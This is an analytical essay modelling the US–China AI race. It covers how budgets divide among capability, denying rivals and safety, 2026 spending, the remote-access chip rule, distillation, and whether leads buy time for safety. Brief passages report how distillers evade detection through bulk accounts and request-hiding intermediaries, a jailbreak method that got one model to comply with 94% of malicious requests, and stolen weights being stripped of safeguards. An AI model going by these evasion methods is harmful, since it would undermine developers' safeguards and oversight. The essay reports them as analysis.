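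In the budget model, let the loser receive 1 − W of whatever the winner's prize is worth. The ratio becomes

x : g : s = (mW + 2b) : dW : 2k

The winner's advantage multiplies both m and d, so a smaller advantage weakens both the race and the denial. The table shows safety's share of the budget when only the winner's safety counts.

| Winner's advantage (W) | No denial | d = 1 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
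| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0 (both get the same) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the loser keeps half, rivals who practise denial at d = 1 spend as much on safety as rivals in a winner-takes-all race who don't practise it at all. W is probably fairly small for two companies whose customers will buy from both, but it is close to 1 for two states that each regard coming second as a disaster. In the model, the loser's share also depends on the winner's system being safe, so each side has a stake in the other's safety work but no way to fund it.

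### Budgets that do not compete

In the model, denial reduces safety because both draw on the same budget. In practice, they mostly don't. AI companies pay for safety work on their own models, while governments run export controls and covert operations. A company that divides its money only between capability and safety puts 20% into safety at any value of d. The contest still reduces safety's share from 33% to 20%, but that share no longer falls further, to 14% and 8%.

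Denial need not reduce safety even when one organisation pays for both, if its budget can grow. Arbatskaya and Mialon's players pay for each activity out of their own pockets and keep what they don't spend. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each of two equal rivals still spends 25 on capability when denial is possible. At d = 0.5, each spends another 12.5 on denial, and its expected profit falls from 25 to 12.5. The money comes entirely out of profits. (Their solution applies only while m + d is no more than 2, since beyond that the two would together spend more than the prize.)

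A company can borrow more money within weeks, but it may wait much longer for chips or for researchers who know how to test its models. The assumption of a fixed budget therefore fits compute and staff better than money, and the next few months better than the next few years.

Separate budgets don't protect safety completely, because a company may have to pay for its own defence against a foreign government. If that defence takes 10% of the company's budget and the company divides the rest as before, safety gets 18% instead of 20%. The loss is smaller if some of the defence spending also counts as safety investment.

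Denial can also shrink the victim's whole budget. Suppose each government's chip controls leave the other country's developers with 70 units of compute instead of 100. A developer that still puts 20% into safety now has 14 units for it instead of 20. This loss wouldn't show up in a study that measured only shares. In the model this makes a catastrophe more likely, because survival depends only on the amount of safety work. In reality the developer would also build a less capable system, which might be less dangerous.

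The budgets would merge if a state took over AI development. One ministry might then decide how many engineers build models, how many break into the rival's data centres and how many test the state's own systems. The original ratio fits that case best. It also fits companies that pay for denial themselves, for example by suing a competitor to delay a release or by buying chips they don't need, though most can also raise more money.

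### Rules that cost little

Under the product form, the share of the budget that goes to denial depends on how decisive denial is, not on its price. If the price of a unit of denial halved, the rivals would buy twice as much and spend the same amount on it.

Export controls are different. A government needs officials to write and enforce a rule, but the number of chips the rule blocks depends little on how much the government spends on them. Once the rule covers every useful chip, further spending does little except improve enforcement. If a rival could usefully spend no more than 1% of its budget on denial, it would divide the remaining 99% between capability and safety at four to one. Even if the denial were severe, safety would still get 19.8% of the budget, compared with 20% if the rival spent nothing on denial.

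The burden of a rule that denies chips to a rival falls mostly on the chip makers that lose sales and on the rival that goes without chips, and neither loss appears in the government's budget. A small budget for denial is therefore weak evidence that the government is doing little of it.

Covert sabotage probably fits the product form better than a rule does, because each operation needs its own preparation and a government that finds a cheaper method can use it against more targets. However, only a limited number of data centres are worth attacking.

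### Safety work that customers pay for

This section has so far assumed that safety only lowers the chance of catastrophe. It may also affect a developer's chance of winning, though writers on AI disagree about whether it helps or hurts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats safety as an "alignment tax" that uses computation and time and so slows development. But safety may also help a developer win, because customers may prefer a model that doesn't insult them or invent facts.

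In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models the second possibility. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before competing for customers.

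The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with a safer model has lower costs and takes business from its competitors, which benefits the firm but not the industry. The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit the firms get from its training. Legal minimum standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

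In the budget model, a gain like this makes safety, s, a factor in a rival's strength, which becomes z = xᵐgᵈsʰ. The exponent h is positive if safety helps the rival win and negative if it makes winning harder. The last term of the ratio changes from 2k to 2k + h.

| Effect of safety on the chance of winning | No denial | d = 1 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the developer down (h = −1/4) | 11% | 8% | 4% |
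| None (h = 0) | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Attracts customers (h = 1/2) | 33% | 25% | 14% |

At h = 1/2, safety gets 33% of the budget in a race without denial, the same share as under cooperation. Safety is then half as useful as capability for winning, and k is also half of b, so competition no longer shifts spending from one to the other. If h were higher, racing rivals would spend more on safety than cooperating ones, as Tsoy's competing firms do. Denial still reduces safety's share because it takes money from every other use.

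Tsoy's model is a valid objection to the claim that competition always reduces safety, but only for kinds of safety that customers can notice. It covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also implies that the provider, which trains the underlying AI model and so has the most influence over those risks, has the weaker incentive for safety.

Work on everyday errors and work on catastrophe may also be largely separate, in which case they compete for the budget with each other as well as with capability. If the first has an exponent of h = 1/2 in the contest and the second keeps the original k = 1/4, each gets 17% of the budget in a race without denial. Total safety spending rises from the original 20% to 33%, but the share that protects against catastrophe falls from 20% to 17%. A developer that publishes a single figure for safety spending could therefore report an increase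 while its work on catastrophic risks declined.

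## Spending on capability, denial and safety in 2026

Most of the money in the AI race goes into data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their combined capital spending for 2026 to reach $720–740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the forecasts the four companies made in January and October.

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
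|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' spending at $777 billion in 2026, eight times their 2020 total, and gives a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate by the data company FactSet, which comes to nearly $800 billion because it includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

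Much of this spending would make sense even without rivals. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and those customers would still need computing power. The speed of the spending is harder to explain without competition. Amazon told investors that it might be "more convenient" to spread the investment over 25 years, but that it had to move faster to take the opportunity. A company with no competitors could have invested a little more slowly.

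Over the twelve months to September, the four companies also had $62 billion in cash left after investment, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. The fall is consistent with a fixed-prize contest, in which total spending rises towards the value of the prize and profits shrink, but any company that builds quickly has less cash at first, whether or not the investment pays off. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40, so it is too early to tell from the cash figures whether the race is wasteful or the investment is good.

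Google also has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, partly to secure computing capacity. The total is not split between building capability and denying it to rivals, so counting it all as building is safer.

Chips are a better measure than dollars for comparing countries. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The projection left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American chips are more powerful on average. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the best American training runs.

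### Safety in the totals

Capital spending shows very little about how much is spent on safety. The same chips can train a model, answer customers or run safety tests, and none of the totals above separates these uses. Safety researchers' salaries are not capital spending. The 5% of compute that Gan's three laboratories put into safety is an assumption of the model, so it can't be used as a measure of actual spending.

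If a company's whole budget grew by 84% in a year, as the four companies' capital spending did, its safety budget would have to grow as fast to keep its share. A safety budget that grew by half would fall from 5% of the total to about 4%, even if that was the company's largest ever increase in safety spending.

Whether that would make the company's models more dangerous depends on what determines how much safety work is needed. Testing one new model thoroughly may take about the same effort however many customers use it. But if the extra compute goes into more capable models that fail in new ways, a 50% increase in safety work may be too little.

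Published safety work gives some idea of what these budgets pay for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber-attacks, fraud, surveillance and attempts to misuse its models in biology. These cases are evidence that safety work is taking place, but they can't be used to estimate its share of compute or staff. They also concern misuse by people, which is a separate expense from work on models that behave in ways their developers never intended.

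To compare companies' spending on safety, outsiders would need to know the share of each company's compute and research staff devoted to catastrophic risks, separately from everyday errors and security. Without those figures, they can judge the balance between capability and denial fairly well, but not how much of the spending on either would otherwise have gone to safety.

### The chip rule of November 2026

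The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers have also needed a licence since November 2023 to export these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. The bureau runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for these sales, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless there is a good reason to grant it.

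Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and let a Chinese laboratory use them over the internet, without any chip entering China or belonging to a Chinese company. The practice grew quickly. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("The Great Migration of Chinese AI", 2026) reports that data centres operating in the Malaysian state of Johor used 10 megawatts for computing in 2021 and 900 in 2025. Early on, Chinese companies carried data by hand. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard disks in their suitcases to use about 300 servers that their employer had rented there.

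The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It has two main parts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The first part applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a government measure for comparing chips. Huxiu equates that to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

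Several details make the first part hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. An operator that bought its chips for other customers still needs a licence before it gives a Chinese company access above the threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Tang (2026) adds in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify who is really using their chips.

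The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that somebody will divert them. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction. American cloud companies can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian ones can, so it helps American builders as well as denying chips to China.

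The same rule formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had already decided not to enforce. It removed a provision that would have controlled the export of certain models' weights, and American efforts at denial now focus on chips.

A threshold of 750 chips is low compared with the largest American training runs, which CSIS put at about 100,000 chips when it wrote. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes that the rule covers almost any AI data centre. But the rule is a licence requirement, so how much access to chips it denies depends on how many licences the government grants.

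### Moonshot and Z.ai

Two Chinese laboratories provide the first evidence of what the rule may do. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Huxiu says that Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The company was already short of compute before the rule, and had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model.

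Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of Reuters' sources blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, so the original delay can't be attributed to the chip rule, though the rule may lengthen it. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source now expects the first quarter of 2027 or later.

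In the week after the rule took effect, Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If that is right, more efficient methods will make up for some of the lost compute, and Z.ai is less far behind than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

This evidence is weak because it comes from a few anonymous people and mostly concerns what they expect to happen. A laboratory may also blame Washington for delays it caused itself. Still, the two cases fit Amegashie's model of sabotage, in which each side raises the other's costs before either decides how much to build. Moonshot and Z.ai are still building, but more slowly and with fewer or worse chips.

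The loss is larger for some Chinese companies than for others. According to Huxiu, Moonshot searched the world for chips, while DeepSeek insisted on training inside China and completed the later stages of training its V4-Pro model on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. A rule against renting chips abroad therefore hurts Moonshot much more than DeepSeek, and may even help DeepSeek against its Chinese competitors.

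China's own chips can replace only part of what its companies lose. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, so a company would need between two and four of them to replace each H100, plus the electricity to run them. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, also has to make these chips on the same limited production lines as chips for phones and cars. Electricity may be easier to obtain than chips. Huxiu describes a planned 800-megawatt computing centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, whose first 120 megawatts took a year to deliver.

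### How a cheap rule can deny so much

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. If the rule removed all of the 23%, China's compute would fall to 77% of its former level. Under the ratio form, this would improve America's odds as much as a 30% increase in American compute.

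A 30% increase in the four companies' capital spending for 2026 would cost about $220 billion. If the government spent $1 billion a year writing and enforcing the rule (an invented, deliberately high figure), the increase would cost more than 200 times as much as denial.

Denial is still far cheaper under the difference form, but by a smaller margin, because the United States would only have to add as much compute as China lost. If the United States has three times as much compute as China, as CSIS projected, that is an increase of about 8%, or less than $60 billion of the same spending.

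Both calculations make the rule look more effective than it is, because some Chinese companies will get licences, rent below the threshold or find other chips. But one year's capital spending buys only part of the compute that America already has, so increasing the whole stock by 30% would cost more than $220 billion. The comparison is good enough to show the order of magnitude, and it explains why a government might choose denial even if it would rather win by building.

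The rule costs the government little because others do most of the work and bear most of the cost. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chip sellers then have to check their buyers, data centres have to check their tenants, and banks have to decide whether a building is still good security for a loan.

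In South-East Asia these costs may be large. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share could reach 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Developers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in the region since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. American investors will lose as well, since US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators. According to Huxiu, some lenders have already frozen loans.

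Neither an export control agency's budget nor chip makers' lost sales measure how much export controls hurt the rival. When chips are scarce, a seller that loses a Chinese customer can find another, so it may lose almost no sales even though the Chinese laboratory still goes without chips. In a glut, the seller would lose the whole sale.

There are signs of this kind of substitution. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips, the B300, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The timing suggests Chinese tenants were leaving, though rents can also fall for other reasons, such as new supply.

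If the United States or its companies take over the empty capacity, denial will partly become a transfer of compute, as in the guns-and-butter model. Each unit that moves from a Chinese laboratory to an American one changes the ratio twice, because it reduces China's compute and adds to America's.

Denial depends on the United States controlling something that China can't easily make or buy elsewhere. The same rule wouldn't deny a rival anything if it came from a government without that control.

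### Distillation

Chinese laboratories can also obtain capability from American models by distillation, without renting American chips. Distillation is generally legal and is common everywhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents on distillation, and found that the practice has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers have American models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies sell software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the outputs for training.

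In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. An American data centre does the computation for that query, and the Chinese developer can use the answer as often as it likes.

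In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic has given the most detailed figures, which cover its Claude models.

| Date of Anthropic's statement | Whom it accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million |
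| June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns, the largest by Alibaba | nearly 200 million |

The February figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June Anthropic wrote to two senators about almost 25,000 more, active over six weeks. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives the September total, of which Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These probably include the 28.8 million from June, so the rows shouldn't be added together. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

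The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability was transferred, because a million careless answers might add very little. The Shanghai researchers considered roughly 5,000 good answers worth having.

People disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described it as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says that distillation makes their development much faster and cheaper. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data.

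American companies and agencies have reasons to attribute Chinese developers' success to copying, and the developers have reasons to attribute it to talent. The documents that Reuters found mostly concern smaller models with selected skills, and distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does. But a company that broke another's terms of use on a large scale would be unlikely to describe it in a patent. Z.ai's delay is perhaps the best evidence, because it suggests that a leading Chinese laboratory relied on distillation enough for safeguards to slow it down. Z.ai released another strong model in the meantime, however, which suggests that it didn't rely on distillation alone.

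The Chinese government encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy for manufacturers that supports it as a way to make AI cheaper to use. The documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to copy American models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

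The two kinds of conflict reinforce each other. Chip controls make a Chinese laboratory's own research more expensive, and distillation lets it skip some of that research. Tighter controls therefore make copying more valuable and increase demand for safeguards against it.

### An arms race over accounts

A distiller has to look like an ordinary customer. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. When one route closes, software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers, in case the American developer has detected the distillation and started sending worse ones.

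American laboratories spend money on defence in this contest by looking for accounts that behave alike, closing them and sharing what they learn. Each side's effort mostly cancels the other's, as in the models of predation and protection. Both sides probably spend very little compared with the cost of data centres, because they work mainly with software and accounts.

A distiller pays the American laboratory for access unless it uses stolen accounts. If it spends $1 million on subscriptions and saves $20 million in research, the laboratory recovers part of what it loses, so its loss is smaller than if someone stole the model's weights. Raising prices would do little to solve the problem, because honest customers would have to pay more too.

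Anthropic argues that safeguards against distillation also protect the public. Its models refuse to help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, but the company considers a model distilled from them unlikely to keep those refusals. Distillation may therefore spread dangerous capabilities without the refusals that limit their misuse.

It is plausible that a distilled model would lack the original's safeguards, because a developer that wants its model to program better collects good code and has no particular reason to collect thousands of refusals. However, a model trained only on ordinary programming answers may not acquire the most dangerous skills either, and the developer can add its own safeguards. The argument therefore depends on what the developer copied and what safeguards it added. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, since measures against distillation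 protect its income.

However, this spending serves safety as well as commercial defence. Anthropic's September report treats distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside biology, fraud and cyber-attacks. A system that detects hundreds of accounts under common control may catch fraudsters as well as competitors. Anthropic would still need most of this spending if Chinese laboratories stopped distilling.

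Accountants would call spending on account monitoring a joint cost, because it serves both safety and defence. Suppose a laboratory spends 10 on monitoring accounts and 5 on testing its models for dangerous behaviour. It can fairly describe all 15 as safety investment, and an economist can fairly describe 10 as defence. Adding the two figures would count the 10 twice and overstate total spending as 25.

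Protecting weights also serves both denial and safety, with higher stakes. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it where its developer can't monitor it. The thief's nationality makes little difference to that danger. Protection improves safety by keeping the weights away from people who would misuse them, so the benefit is greatest for the most capable models.

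Some defences that help against competitors do nothing for safety or even harm it. The three agencies report that distillers try to extract a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. A laboratory can respond by hiding that reasoning from everyone outside, but independent researchers then lose one way to check whether a model is deceiving its users. The laboratory could avoid this by giving trusted researchers access, but that again takes staff and money.

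### American companies, the United States and China

Rivalry among the large American companies is mainly a productive contest. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars on capacity that customers use, and their spending to prevent distillation protects their own models. They may still have too little money or time left for safety, because in formal models of the race to build AI first, companies can cut back on safety without harming one another.

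The companies also influence denial through appeals to policymakers and others in the industry, which cost almost nothing compared with a data centre. In its February statement, Anthropic called for rapid action by industry and policymakers, and it sent its June letter to senators before a hearing on AI. If such appeals lead to a rule that keeps chips or models from a competitor, Anthropic benefits from denial that doesn't appear in any AI budget. It may still be sincere and correct in its warnings.

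American companies build most of the country's AI capability, while the government does most of the work of denying it to China. CSIS describes chip controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is to expand American compute. The country as a whole spends overwhelmingly on building, but denial is a large part of its effort when judged by the effect on China, since one rule threatens nearly a quarter of China's compute. That effect is a better guide than spending to how Beijing sees the rivalry.

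Spending on denial is too small a share of the total to displace much safety work at American companies. Denial must therefore affect safety in other ways, such as by gaining time or provoking a reaction.

China also spends mainly on building, though it has fewer chips than America and more of its effort goes to appropriation. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to a loan for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly for data centres in South-East Asia. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and Huxiu reports that serving them has left fewer chips for training. ByteDance, much like its American competitors, is in a productive contest for customers.

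Distilling a rival's models is a form of appropriation. It matters more for China than for the United States because the country that is behind has more to learn from its rival's models. But the US agencies say only that the Chinese government is likely to be aware of the distillation campaigns, not that it directs them. For the most part, companies are copying foreign companies, which find it hard to sue across a border.

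China practices less denial in AI itself because American laboratories depend on few Chinese AI products. Its strongest means of denial is in mining and refining. Garcia Herrero points to its dominance of critical minerals, especially rare earths, which gave it leverage in the 2025 exchange of export controls and will give it leverage again when the trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

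## Whether denying a rival buys time for safety

A government can slow a rival's AI development with a rule that costs the government very little. Many defenders of chip controls argue that such a rule also makes AI safer, because a leader that nobody can soon overtake can slow down and test what it builds.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that holding China back could buy time for safety. If the United States and China were level, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and opponents of any American safety law could answer that China would jump ahead. If America were two years ahead, it could "spend six months of those two years" on safety and still be 18 months in front. A country can also gain a lead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for caution, whereas export controls widen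 the gap without using up that time. Amodei called this his best guess and said it might be futile.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would also gain commercially from these measures, because it competes with Chinese laboratories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes the position of Anthropic and its allies in Washington more bluntly, saying that America can accept limits on the speed of its own AI development only if China slows down too.

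In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, so six months would cut it to 60%. A leader eight months ahead that used a quarter of its lead for safety research would get two months of it and cut the hazard only to 84%. If those figures are anywhere near right, the size of the lead matters a lot.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. A country that stops research for six months uses up six months of its research lead, but it keeps its chips, which it can later use to run more experiments or put more AI systems to work. On this view, America could slow down without losing much, as long as it keeps its advantage in chips.

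### A leader and a laggard

The budget model, which divides spending among capability, denial and safety, has so far had equal rivals. If p is a side's own chance of winning, its best split becomes

x : g : s = m(1 − p) + b : d(1 − p) : k

A side that becomes 1% stronger raises its chance of winning, p, by (1 − p)%, which is half a percent for equal rivals but only a tenth of a percent for a side that already wins nine times in ten. The leader therefore has less reason to spend on winning, while a safer system is worth as much to it as before. The table uses the earlier values (m = 1, b = 1/2, k = 1/4) with d = 1.

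| | Capability | Denial | Safety | Chance of catastrophe if this side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (p = 0.9) | 63% | 11% | 26% | 15% |
| Equal rivals (p = 0.5) | 57% | 29% | 14% | 27% |
| Laggard (p = 0.1) | 55% | 35% | 10% | 34% |

The leader puts nearly twice as much of its budget into safety as an equal rival does. Since the leader usually wins, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 27% to 17%, which supports Amodei's argument.

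However, the calculation assumes that only the winner's system can do harm. If each side's system could separately cause a catastrophe, the chance of one falls only from 47% to 44%, because the laggard's system becomes more dangerous as the leader's becomes safer. Chip controls would also shrink the laggard's whole budget, including the part that goes to safety work.

### More safety or more capability

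In the model, a lead lets the leader shift 18% of its budget away from denying its rival, but a third of that goes to capability instead of safety. The leader spends even more on capability if a better system adds more to the prize. With b = 2 instead of 1/2, a lead raises safety's share of the budget only from 8% to 10%.

Decisions in a leading country are also split among competing companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all be two years ahead of China and still be level with one another, and each would then have as much reason to hurry as any company with an equal rival. Amodei answers in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind every American company. If so, a national lead makes a safety law easier to pass, but it doesn't make companies slow down without one.

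In the favourable scenario in Anthropic's *2028* paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is still growing. The paper doesn't describe a leader that slows down, and a country that stopped for six months would see its lead shrink unless its rival slowed even more. The paper says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, which is a different use of the time from safety research.

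*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing down. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for research on making AI behave as intended. He thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. His plan combines a slower pace at home with continued export controls.

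Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different objection in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. They use a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems' capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can warn that a new system will leave that range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, an ability they call *capability restraint*. A racing developer has little of it, so its audits, forecasts and tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value. Racing also leaves less time for the research itself. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

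This argument counts against some kinds of denial but not others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if it acts mainly to reach AGI first, which gives it reason to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. A government that denied its rival chips so that it could slow its own development would not be racing in this sense and might gain some capability restraint, whereas one that denied chips while speeding up would be racing. CSIS describes American strategy as the second kind, since the strategy pairs export controls with a push to expand American compute.

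Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that leads last. They report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means that a company can resist the best-equipped states. If a spy copied the leader's best model during a six-month pause, the leader could lose most of the lead that allowed it to pause. Buying time for safety therefore depends on protecting the leader's models as well as denying a rival.

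### How the laggard responds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice between two countries with the following payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to country A.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly, it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other side races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. If racing would make the rival certain to race too, then with these numbers holding back is better when the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. That threshold is only an illustration, since they intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but the disagreement over racing is largely about how likely the rival is to race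 even if the country holds back.

Chip controls may lead a country that cannot buy chips to conclude that its rival means to dominate it. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) notes that China responded to American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization. It is also hard to persuade a rival to slow down under a plan that would keep it behind. When Amodei's September essay combined a slowdown with a call to stop selling powerful chips to China, Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

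Anthropic believes that safety talks with China have the best prospects when America has a large lead. Recent events don't settle whether that is right, but some cooperation has been possible without a large lead. In September 2026, when Chinese models were only months behind, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The laggard may also neglect safety, as it does in the budget model. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures fit the model but don't show that being behind caused the neglect, because Chinese companies might have done as little safety work with all the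 chips they wanted. A fall in their safety work after the controls tightened would be better evidence.

### Chinese chips and American sales

Controls on foreign chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy local ones, and the extra sales help Chinese chip makers improve. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in May 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that controls are hastening China's progress in this way. It cites analysts who expected Huawei's next chip to match Nvidia's H100 at 60–70% of the cost. That forecast looks too optimistic, since Garcia Herrero estimates that leading Chinese chips were still far below the H100 in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

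China's effort to make its own chips also began before the controls. By ITIF's own figures, the government set up investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the first controls on AI chips in 2022. A third fund, of 344 billion yuan, followed in 2024, and the controls may have made it larger.

Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI takes until 2040, chip controls could leave America facing a self-sufficient rival when the critical period arrives. People who expect slower progress therefore have less reason to accept the argument for denial.

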